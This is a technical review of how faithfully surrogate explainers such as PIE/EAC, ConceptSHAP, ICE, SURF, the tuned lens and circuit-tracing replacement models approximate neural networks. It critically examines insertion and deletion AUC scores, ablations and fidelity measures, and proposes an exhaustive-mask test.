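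In a simplified experiment with ResNet-20, the student's predictions did not fully match its teacher's even on the images it had trained on, so too little data was not the main cause of the mismatch. Agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Switching to the Adam optimizer reduced agreement.

Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, the student still ended up far from the teacher, but with 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's weights before training barely changed agreement on test images, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start.

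A student able to copy its teacher exactly still failed to do so, which counts against treating expressive power as sufficient, as Sun and colleagues tend to do in their first premise. The result also shows that a network's trained weights can help another model imitate it. But the successful students started with some of the teacher's weights in every layer, while PIE has the original network's weights only in its last layer.

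As another control, they compared each student's agreement with its teacher to the agreement between that teacher and a student of a different, independently trained network. The other student often agreed with the teacher almost as well, presumably because accurate networks give many of the same answers. Similarly, PIE might work equally well with the final layer of another ImageNet network whose features have been aligned with ResNet-50's. If so, the benefit would come from general knowledge about which classes resemble each other, not from reusing the target model's own computation.

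Training a PIE surrogate with a linear front end cannot get stuck in the way Stanton and colleagues found, because its loss is convex. Training could get stuck this way in Zaval and Ozer's nonlinear version, where the frozen layer might change the final result as well as the speed of training.

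## What the published experiments on PIE show

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, PIE scored better on insertion and deletion AUC than every surrogate they compared it with. These scores measure how well a surrogate ranks concepts. A surrogate can rank concepts well even when its outputs are far from the network's, so these results are only indirect evidence that PIE approximates the network better.

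### How insertion and deletion AUC work

The insertion and deletion scores both start from a ranking of the concepts by importance. For insertion, the researcher hides the whole image, reveals the concepts one at a time from the top of the ranking, and records the target model's probability for its original predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve (AUC). A good ranking makes the probability rise early, so a higher score is better. Deletion starts from the full image and hides the concepts in the same order. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a lower score is better.

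If each of the *n* concepts counts as one step and $y_0, \dots, y_n$ are the probabilities along the way, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{y_{j-1}+y_j}{2}$$

The table applies this to the beagle photograph.

| Score and ranking | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion: head, body, grass | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Deletion: head, body, grass | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
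| Insertion: grass, body, head | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Deletion: grass, body, head | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Reversing a ranking swaps its insertion and deletion scores, because hiding concepts from the top of a list produces the same images as revealing them from the bottom. A random ranking therefore has the same expected score on both, provided the researcher fills hidden areas the same way in each test. The gap between the scores shows how far a ranking is from chance. *Poly-CAM* (2022) proposes this gap, insertion minus deletion, as a combined score.

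Researchers compute insertion and deletion scores in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the original version, by Petsiuk and colleagues, in which insertion starts from a blurred photograph and deletion sets pixels to zero. Both scores use partly hidden images, which look unlike the natural photographs a network was trained on. *Poly-CAM* uses blur to lessen this problem.

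Insertion AUC also depends on the width of each step. Suppose a dog fills 40% of a photograph, SAM returns it as one of 20 concepts, and the network's probability jumps from 0 to 1 when the dog appears. A ranking that puts the dog first has an insertion AUC of 0.975 if every concept counts as one step, but 0.80 if each step is as wide as the concept's share of the pixels. Sun and colleagues do not specify the step width or the fill colour. Counting each concept as one step would favour their method over methods based on superpixels, because their method can reveal a whole object in one step.

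### A good ranking does not require a close fit

The ranking alone determines which partly hidden images the target model receives, so surrogates that rank the concepts identically get the same insertion and deletion scores. In the beagle example, both linear surrogates and the logistic one rank the head first, the body second and the grass third. All three score 0.48 on insertion and 0.21 on deletion, although their average squared errors over the eight masks range from 0.0025 to 0.023.

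A surrogate with a much worse fit can even score better. The table compares two linear surrogates for the network whose probability of "bicycle" is 0.9 if all five parts of the bicycle are visible and 0 otherwise, with 0.1 added whenever the road is visible. All masks are weighted equally.

| Coefficients | R-squared | Rank of the road | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares fit | 0.24 | First | 0.17 | 0.23 |
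| Shapley values, with an intercept of zero | −7 | Last | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The second surrogate predicts the network's outputs far worse than a constant would, but it wins on both scores.

The scores also depend on very few masks. With 30 concepts, insertion and deletion together use 60 of about a billion possible masks. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zaval and Ozer report how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target model's on masks outside the training set.

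A difference in AUC is still informative if only the surrogate changes. It means the surrogates ranked the concepts differently, and the one with better scores found an order that suits the network better.

### EAC against LIME

Sun and colleagues' main comparison does not hold other factors constant. It compares EAC with seven other methods and three variants in explaining ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The table gives average AUC over three runs, in percent, for EAC and its two closest competitors. DeepLIFT traces the output back through the network's layers instead of using a surrogate.

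| Score | EAC | LIME | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | 83.40 | 76.64 | 75.24 |
| COCO, insertion | 83.40 | 79.03 | 78.20 |
| ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | 23.80 | 25.31 | 25.26 |
| COCO, deletion | 16.64 | 17.34 | 17.03 |

In Sun and colleagues' table, LIME is the second-best method on insertion for both datasets, and EAC leads it by 6.8 points on ImageNet and 4.4 on COCO. However, they call DeepLIFT second best and put EAC's ImageNet lead at 8.2 points. On deletion, EAC leads LIME by 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.7 on COCO.

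These gaps are large compared with the variation between runs, since the standard deviations for EAC and LIME are all below 0.07. But LIME ranked superpixels and EAC ranked SAM's regions, so the table cannot show which surrogate was better. The choice of units can greatly affect the scores. When Sun and colleagues grouped pixels for DeepLIFT by eroding and dilating regions instead of using superpixels, its insertion score on ImageNet fell from 75.24 to 14.71.

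Hasić reprints ImageNet results for three other networks, and EAC led LIME on all of them. Its insertion score was 13.4 points higher on both MobileNet-v2 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and 23.0 points higher on ResNet-18. On deletion, it led by under 2 points on all three. ResNet-18's final layer restricts a linear front end more than those of the other two networks, so EAC's large insertion lead there is poor evidence that PIE wins by being more expressive. EAC and LIME also use different segments, which could explain the lead.

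In a separate test, six graduate students chose the most understandable of eight explanations for each of 200 images, with three students judging each image. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and they preferred EAC on 137 of those, DeepLIFT on 13 and LIME on 3. This is good evidence that people like explanations made of whole objects, but it does not show how well PIE imitates ResNet-50.

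### Changing only the surrogate

The ablation, which changes one component of a method at a time, is more relevant. Sun and colleagues kept the Monte Carlo sampling the same and replaced PIE with either a "standard linear surrogate model" or a version of PIE without parameter sharing, meaning without ResNet-50's final-layer weights. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs and the processing time in seconds.

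| Score | PIE | Linear model | PIE without parameter sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion | 81.78 (245 s) | 78.11 (36 s) | 50.40 (288 s) |
| ImageNet, deletion | 12.47 (244 s) | 14.08 (31 s) | 32.87 (289 s) |
| COCO, insertion | 87.08 (252 s) | 74.86 (67 s) | 42.86 (250 s) |
| COCO, deletion | 13.71 (203 s) | 14.36 (131 s) | 38.36 (222 s) |

PIE had the best score in every row, leading the linear model by 12.2 points on COCO insertion, 3.7 on ImageNet insertion, and 1.6 and 0.7 on deletion. Sun and colleagues give no standard deviations here, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller leads are reliable. The linear model took about a seventh of PIE's time on ImageNet.

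The PIE paper concludes that the linear baseline "over-simplifies the target model". But if PIE's front end is also linear, the linear baseline can be simpler than PIE only if it lacks a softmax over the classes.

The version without parameter sharing did far worse, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that sharing the layer works. But with a linear front end, this version can almost certainly represent everything PIE can, whether its final layer was trained or frozen at random values, so it probably did worse because training failed.

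The size of the drop supports this reading. Insertion minus deletion was 69 points for PIE on ImageNet and 73 on COCO. Without the shared layer, it was 18 and 4.5, so the ranking on COCO was hardly better than chance, assuming the same fill for both scores. The linear model did not use ResNet-50's final layer either, but it scored 64 and 60, so a surrogate can evidently rank concepts well without that layer. Sun and colleagues used one learning rate for all their experiments, and it may have been wrong for a version with an untrained layer.

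The PIE paper says parameter sharing reduces processing time, but on COCO insertion PIE took 252 seconds and the version without parameter sharing took 250.

### The missing baseline and the mismatched scores

The natural baseline for the ablation is Shapley values estimated from ResNet-50's own outputs. These contain no surrogate error, so they would show how much each surrogate loses by approximating the network. Sun and colleagues entered "N/A" for this baseline because it took too long to run.

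They add that they tried slightly fewer samples and that the AUC was "much lower" than for all three surrogates, but they give no figure. The remark is puzzling because even a tenfold cut, from 50,000 samples per concept to 5,000, would leave a standard error of at most 0.014 in each Shapley value. If "much lower" refers to insertion, the network's own Shapley values ranked the concepts worse than those of the surrogate that had barely learned anything. The cut may have been far larger than "slightly" suggests, or the setup may have contained a mistake. If neither is true, a surrogate can score a higher AUC than the network it imitates, and a higher AUC does not indicate a closer approximation.

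Hasić's results make a mistake or a drastic cut more likely. Monte Carlo estimates of Shapley values for Quickshift superpixels on ResNet-50, apparently made without a surrogate, scored 82.27 on insertion and 24.16 on deletion and took about 25 seconds per image. Those scores are close to EAC's 83.40 and 23.80 in the main comparison, and the insertion score is well above LIME's 76.64, although the images may have differed.

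PIE's own scores also differ between the two tables. On ImageNet deletion, it scored 23.80 in the main comparison and 12.47 in the ablation, a difference of 11.3 points, which is seven times its lead over the linear model. On COCO insertion, its score rose from 83.40 to 87.08. Sun and colleagues do not explain the changes. They may have used different images for each table, but if so, the scores depend heavily on the choice of images, which makes the missing standard deviations more important.

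### Adding a hidden layer

Zaval and Ozer reran the original EAC and got 23.56 on ImageNet deletion, which agrees with the main comparison but not with the ablation. They drew 10,000 random images from each dataset and averaged three runs. They tried three activation functions between the two linear layers of their own front end.

| Front end | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion |
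|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one linear layer | 84.04 | 23.56 | 83.87 | 17.31 |
| Two layers, tanh | 85.60 | 22.10 | 85.22 | 16.11 |
| Two layers, ReLU | 85.20 | 22.63 | 84.90 | 16.44 |
| Two layers, sigmoid | 83.57 | 24.43 | 83.61 | 17.82 |

Tanh and ReLU improved all four scores, but sigmoid worsened them. The extra layer added only 5 seconds to a processing time of 212 to 250 seconds. Zaval and Ozer attribute the improvement to the front end being more flexible, which lets it model the target network more closely.

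That explanation is plausible, since a nonlinear front end can represent interactions in the log-odds. But tanh and sigmoid are the same curve up to scaling and shifting:

$$\tanh(x) = 2\,\text{sigmoid}(2x) - 1$$

Tanh is a scaled and shifted sigmoid, and the linear layers on either side can absorb the scaling and shift, assuming they include the usual constant terms. With the same number of hidden units, the tanh and sigmoid versions can therefore represent the same functions, so the 2.0-point difference between them on ImageNet insertion must come from training. That difference is larger than the 1.6 points by which tanh beat the original, so training differences alone could produce a gain of the size that Zaval and Ozer found. They used the same learning rate and number of passes for every version, which may have suited some better than others.

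### Tests by other researchers

Three other groups have published comparisons with EAC, but none repeated the ablation. *Beyond Pixels* comes closest to a direct comparison with LIME, because it gives both methods segments from SAM. It reports results for 50 images and a ResNet.

| Test | LIME with SAM segments | EAC |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone preserves the prediction | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
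| Same, with a different background | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Removing the explanation changes the prediction | 27 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Average spread of scores over repeated runs (lower is better) | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Time per image | 8.0 s | 326.7 s |

EAC won most of the tests, and *Beyond Pixels* attributes this to EAC's use of the network's internal representations. The comparison cannot confirm that, because the methods differed in other ways. EAC estimates Shapley values while LIME reports regression coefficients, and LIME had only 256 masks per image and improved markedly with more. The segments also differed, because *Beyond Pixels* discards small regions, removes overlaps and fills the gaps. The second row is a reason for caution about all tests of this kind, since changing what surrounds the explanation reversed the result.

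Hasić's method without a surrogate, which reveals and removes each concept on its own, scored 91.10 on insertion and 8.99 on deletion for ResNet-50. The comparison takes EAC's scores, 83.40 and 23.80, from Sun and colleagues. The two methods used different segments because Hasić combined SAM with its successor, SAM 2. Still, a method can evidently score very well on insertion and deletion without approximating the network or considering most combinations of concepts.

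*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the least favourable results for EAC. It tests EAC on models that classify a photograph by comparing it with text descriptions, using 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each model. The table also includes RISE, which scores pixels by averaging many random masks weighted by the model's output, and Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear surrogate with Lundberg and Lee's weights. Each cell gives insertion, then deletion, in percent.

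| Model | EAC | RISE | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 43.5, 37.9 | 53.5, 16.2 | 35.9, 28.1 |
| CLIP (ResNet-101) | 27.6, 23.3 | 40.3, 7.2 | 17.7, 12.0 |
| ImageBind | 45.6, 38.9 | 47.0, 15.3 | 47.1, 37.4 |
| LanguageBind | 43.4, 15.6 | 47.5, 11.5 | 31.1, 21.0 |

EAC did worse than RISE on every score. It did better than Kernel SHAP on insertion for three of the four models, but worse on deletion for three. On the first three models, EAC's insertion score was only 4 to 7 points above its deletion score, so its rankings were not much better than chance.

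Chen, Liang and colleagues observe that SAM sometimes returns regions that are too large. Their formula makes each step as wide as its share of the input, so a ranking gains less from revealing a large object all at once. But the regions are unlikely to be the whole problem. Their own method, LIMA, searches for a good order by querying the model directly, and it scored 71.5 on insertion and 19.1 on deletion for CLIP (ViT-L) with SAM's regions. EAC's surrogate may have fitted these models badly, since they have no ordinary final layer for PIE to copy. Chen, Liang and colleagues do not describe what they used instead.

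## Other methods that pass an explanation through the network's own layers

EAC uses PIE only to estimate Shapley values. Several other methods also pass an explanation through the target model's own late layers, but they do so to test it. A correct output may then be partly due to those layers rather than to the explanation.

Most of these methods represent a concept as a direction in the network's internal features, such as one that responds to grass in many photographs, rather than as a segment of one photograph.

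### Rebuilding the features from concepts

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConceptSHAP, which has nearly the same structure as PIE. The method splits the target model at an intermediate layer. At each position in the image, a concept's score is the dot product of its direction with the features there, or zero if the product is below a threshold. A small trained network with 500 hidden units approximates the features from these scores, and the target model's remaining layers, kept frozen, classify the result. Unlike PIE's front end, this network takes scores instead of a mask and covers a whole dataset.

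The result is a completeness score:

$$\eta = \frac{a_c - a_r}{a_f - a_r}$$

Here $a_c$ is the accuracy of labels predicted from the concept scores, $a_f$ is the target model's accuracy and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Shapley values then divide η among the concepts. On film reviews, where the target model was 90% accurate, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Random guessing gets half of the reviews right, so labels predicted from the four concepts must have been about 89% accurate. Both $a_c$ and $a_f$ are measured against the true labels, so a surrogate could score well while making different mistakes from the target model.

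Yeh and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the late layers: there is less to train, and the score takes the target model's own architecture and parameters into account. The second reason is weaker than it looks because the score is defined using the best possible trained network. For any set of concept scores, that network only has to output a feature vector that the late layers assign to the likeliest class, so any late layers that can produce every class would give the same score.

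*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves a formula for the best possible agreement with the model in the simplest case, where the concept and the prediction are both yes-or-no. The result does not depend on what the late layers compute. Suppose half of the images contain the concept, and the target model answers yes for 90% of those and for 20% of the others. The best possible agreement is then 85%, the average of 90% and 80%. In practice, the late layers can still affect the score by making training easier or harder, as in PIE.

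ICE (invertible concept-based explanations), from *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), rebuilds a network's features without training another network. Before ResNet-50 averages its features, they form a table with 49 rows, one per position, and 2,048 columns. ICE uses non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate such tables as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. With ten concepts, one table holds ten concept scores for each position, and the other holds a direction for each concept. Multiplying the two gives approximate features, which then pass through the original classifier.

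ICE has two measures of fidelity. One is top-1 agreement, the share of images for which the rebuilt features produce the same label as the original features. The other is the error in the logit of the true class, divided by the size of that logit.

### The objection to borrowed layers

Kumar and Ahuja argue that such measures overrate explanations. A reader who sees a few concepts and their importance scores still has to work out how they lead to the prediction, and a surrogate should represent that mental step. No reader can rebuild 2,048 features and multiply them by the final layer. They write that an explanation that needs such a surrogate "just shifts the interpretation issue downstream". They want a surrogate to be as simple as possible and to use everything in the explanation, including the importance scores. They also want the error to cover all classes, not just the predicted or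 true one.

Their alternative, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), only multiplies and adds:

$$\hat{\ell}_i = b_i + \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, s_{i,k}$$

Here $s_{i,k}$ is the score of concept *k* for class *i*, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance and $b_i$ is the final layer's bias. The method needs no training. The final layer already has this form, because each logit is the length of that class's row in *W*, times the feature vector's projection onto the row's direction, plus the bias. One concept per class is therefore enough to explain that layer perfectly.

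Suppose the row for "beagle" is (3, 4), which has length 5, the bias is zero and the feature vector is (2, 1). The logit is then 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The perfect explanation has a single concept, the direction (0.6, 0.8), with an importance of 5. The concept's score is 2, so the explanation gives the correct logit, 5 × 2 = 10. If the importance is changed to 0.3, SURF gives a logit of 0.6. ICE's measure still gives 10 because it doesn't use the importance. It rebuilds the features as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and multiplies them by the row (3, 4). The retained layer supplies the correct factor of 5, while the explanation shown to the reader lists 0.3.

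### Scores for random explanations

Kumar and Ahuja ran this check on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to sort Caltech-101 photographs into 101 categories. They started from the perfect explanation, randomised the importances, and then randomised the directions as well. A sound measure should give a worse score after each randomisation.

They compared top-1 agreement and the error in the probabilities. For one image, the probability error is

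$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

The error is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities and 1 when their probabilities have no overlap. If the target model gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and the surrogate gives them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the top label is the same but the error is 0.50. SURF also includes the average absolute error in the logits. Its drawback is that adding 3 to all of one model's logits can raise it by up to 3 without changing any probability.

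Each cell gives top-1 agreement, then the probability error.

| Explanation | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0 | 9.02%, 0.865 | 100%, 0 |
| Random importances | 100%, 0 | 9.02%, 0.865 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

The random importances do not affect ICE's surrogate, for the same reason as in the beagle example. SURF's top-1 agreement hardly falls either, but its probability error rises to 0.862. The random importances lie between 0 and 1, which probably makes the logits so small that all the classes get similar probabilities.

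ConceptSHAP's surrogate, trained here with cross-entropy, gives the best score by far to the worst explanation. Its result for the perfect explanation seems to come from failed training. That explanation's scores are the logits without their biases, each divided by a constant. If no row of the final layer is a weighted sum of the others, a network with 500 hidden units can turn these scores into features that produce the correct logits. Training may have missed this solution because Kumar and Ahuja started the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times its usual default.

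The 97.6% for random directions may be correct. About a hundred random directions keep much of the information that separates the classes, so a trained network can recover the label if it receives all the scores together. However, the formula in the paper gives each class only its own score, which would make 97.6% very hard to reach. Despite the 97.6%, the surrogate's logits were off by 168 on average, compared with about 3 for the other two surrogates.

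The check is therefore good evidence that a trained surrogate can give misleading scores, but weaker evidence that completeness favours random concepts in principle.

### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods, with five concepts per class. The table shows the results for the same ResNet-50.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
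| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

The most faithful method was the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection, here five out of 505. It also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, VGG11 (0.567) and InceptionV3 (0.226). When Kumar and Ahuja applied it to a network that estimates people's ages, the autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. The network's estimates differed from people's true ages by 5.14 years.

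If the target model gives its first choice a probability of 0.89, a surrogate that gives all 101 classes equal probability has an error of 0.88. CRAFT, which also uses matrix factorisation, does no better, although it usually picks the right label. ICE's surrogate picks the right label almost every time but must usually be giving it far too little probability. Multiplying all of ICE's logits by the same number, greater than 1, might remove much of the error without changing which concepts matter.

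The importances may be part of the problem. ICE and CRAFT calculate them from how sensitive the output is to each concept, so they need not be on the same scale as the logits. For MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept by several directions instead of one, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the final layer's weights. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a method's importances work as weights in a sum. Kumar and Ahuja would consider that fair, since a reader who can't combine the importances into an output has not learned how the output arises.

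Some methods reproduce the logits exactly by adding a remainder that nobody can interpret. HU-MCD, which Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues present in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, groups SAM's regions from many photographs into concepts. The concepts' contributions add up to the exact logit only if one includes the part of the features that no concept covers. In one of their examples, the concepts have a completeness of 0.66 out of 1. For the benchmark, Kumar and Ahuja set the remainder to zero, because an explanation can't show it to the reader.

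### Sufficient information and readable explanations

ConceptSHAP's completeness score is meant to test whether the concepts contain enough information to recover the prediction. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users look for missing concepts if the score is too low. Yeh and colleagues also note that a high score for concepts that make no sense to people may mean that the network relies on something hard to explain. Neither use requires the reader to repeat the surrogate's computation.

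Completeness and linear fit differ for a network that outputs "unicycle" when exactly one of two wheels is visible. The wheels together have a completeness of 1, because they determine the output, while each wheel alone has a completeness of 0. Yeh and colleagues use the same pattern as an example. The best linear surrogate for this output is a constant, so someone using a linear measure would reject concepts that contain all the necessary information.

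SURF avoids this problem by covering only the final layer, where the target model's logits are linear in the features. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF does not apply to concepts from intermediate layers, which are followed by nonlinear steps. ConceptSHAP can use those layers.

ConceptSHAP's defence does not apply to PIE, because a mask determines the altered photograph, and so always contains enough information to determine the network's output. But nobody has to read a PIE surrogate, so the explanation improves if the frozen layer makes the Shapley values more accurate. The explanation still does not show how the highlighted dog leads to "beagle", because it leaves out the front end's 2,048 numbers and the weights that turn them into logits.

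### The tuned lens

Language models allow a direct comparison between using a network's output layer unchanged and training a map that feeds into it. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds to those numbers. The output layer turns the last hidden state into logits for the next token. The logit lens applies the output layer to an earlier hidden state to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

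This often fails, because earlier layers may represent the same information differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a trained linear map and a constant for each layer:

$$\text{logits}_j = W\,\text{norm}(A_j h_j + a_j)$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state at layer *j*, $A_j$ and $a_j$ are the trained map and constant, and "norm" is the model's normalisation step, which rescales its input. The logit lens leaves out $A_j$ and $a_j$. As in PIE, *W* is frozen and training minimises the KL divergence from the target model's final probabilities.

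On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers, the KL divergence between its average probabilities and the final layer's was 4 to 5 bits, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. The tuned lens, which adds the map, had much less bias and predicted the next token better in every model family tested.

Belrose and colleagues also tried training a new output layer at each depth. This took considerably more training and often gave worse predictions, though they give no figures. Apart from the normalisation step, a new output layer can represent everything the tuned lens can, so the difference must come mainly from training. This somewhat supports the idea behind PIE's frozen layer. But the tuned lens also has far fewer parameters to fit than a new output layer, which is not true of PIE's front end for ResNet-50.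 With 50,000 tokens and 5,000 features, the tuned lens's map has 25 million parameters and a new output layer has 250 million.

They also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens's output, then erased each one by setting it to its average value and ran the model's remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. Sun and colleagues report no such test for PIE.

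A lens that predicts the final output well may still show the intermediate steps poorly. Suppose a model must name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A middle layer may represent "Texas", but training rewards the lens for producing "Austin" as early as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

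Two other recent comparisons found little benefit from the trained map. *LatentLens* (2026) used both lenses to interpret image patches inside four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The tuned lens increased the share of interpretable patches by 1.8 percentage points for one combination and reduced it for the other three. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open language model can explain a closed one, replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens did not significantly change the results. That was an exploratory test with 100 prompts and one training run per lens.

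### Replacement models

Circuit tracing keeps much more of the network. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attention layers and the output layer but replaces the MLP blocks with a transcoder. The transcoder rebuilds each block's output from about a hundred active features per token, chosen from as many as 10 million in an 18-layer test model. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. Unlike PIE's front end, the transcoder learns from the network's internal values, using the outputs of the blocks it replaces.

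The resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Newer papers report closer matches on other tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts about storing and using memories. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] and produced qualitatively the same images.

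To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at the values they have on that prompt and add a correction for the transcoder's error at each layer. The corrected model then gives exactly the original outputs, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt. This match doesn't measure the quality of the explanation, because the corrections guarantee it by "absorb[ing] whatever the transcoders fail to capture" (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

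Circuit tracing therefore measures how much of the output depends on the corrections. It builds a graph whose nodes are the features, input tokens and corrections. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from corrections, weighted toward nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through any correction.

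If every node gets 10% of its input from corrections, completeness is 0.90, but only 0.73 of the influence along a three-step path avoids them. Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score. In one pair of graphs, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to all later layers at once, had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while separate transcoders for each layer had 0.78 and 0.37. In another example, the average path length was 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the separate ones. Raising each completeness to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores, so most of the gain in the replacement score may come from shorter paths.

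Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can misrepresent the original computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler graph is unfaithful if the original model works through such a chain.

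Recent scores vary with the model and the transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares transcoders at the same budget of 360 active features per token. Its method of sharing that budget across layers raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902.

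Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the corrected replacement model and made the corresponding changes in the original model. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew from layer to layer, even though the two models give identical outputs when no features are changed.

Retaining the attention layers can leave a gap in the explanation that none of these scores measures. In one example, a model chooses (B), 1945, in answer to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer back to the "B" in the list of options but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct. That step determined where the model attended, and the method takes attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

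## How to test which approximation is more accurate

No published experiment on PIE measures how closely its outputs match the target model's on new masks. The test proposed here would measure this, and other researchers have already used most of its parts.

### Running the network on every mask

If a photograph has few enough concepts, the experimenter can run the target model on every possible mask. Ten concepts give 1,024 masks and 15 give 32,768. At 35 images a second, a plausible speed for ResNet-50, a photograph with 15 concepts takes about 16 minutes, and 100 of them take about 26 hours. Sun and colleagues needed more than 24 hours for one photograph. If SAM returns more than 15 regions, the experimenter can keep the 14 largest that do not overlap and merge the rest of the photograph into a 15th.

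Each surrogate is trained on a sample of these masks and tested on the rest. The full set of outputs also gives the exact Shapley values, the baseline missing from Sun and colleagues' ablation.

Researchers who develop estimators of Shapley values already work this way. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) introduced a software library whose stored test cases include the model's output on every mask for inputs with up to 16 parts, which means up to 65,536 masks per input. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) describes a typical image test, which uses ResNet-18, 14 superpixels, a grey fill and the probability of the class the network originally predicted. Such test cases store one number per mask, which is enough for a linear surrogate of one class. PIE needs all 1,000 class probabilities, so testing it would require new runs of the network.

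### Measuring the error

For the class being explained, a natural measure is the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the target model's probabilities on masks outside the training set. Burger justifies the squaring with the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts that equals the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If the target model's probability were the true chance of the event, the surrogate's expected Brier score would exceed the target model's by exactly the squared difference between their probabilities.

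A surrogate can match this one probability and get the other 999 wrong. The KL divergence covers all of them:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

Here *p* is the target model's distribution for one mask and *p′* is the surrogate's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The table gives an invented example with three classes.

| | Target model | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
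|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Basset hound | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Fire engine | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Squared error for "beagle" | | 0 | 0.0025 |
| KL divergence | | 0.22 | 0.005 |

Surrogate A matches the network exactly on "beagle" but swaps the other two classes. Surrogate B is slightly off on all three, but its divergence from the network is about 40 times smaller than A's.

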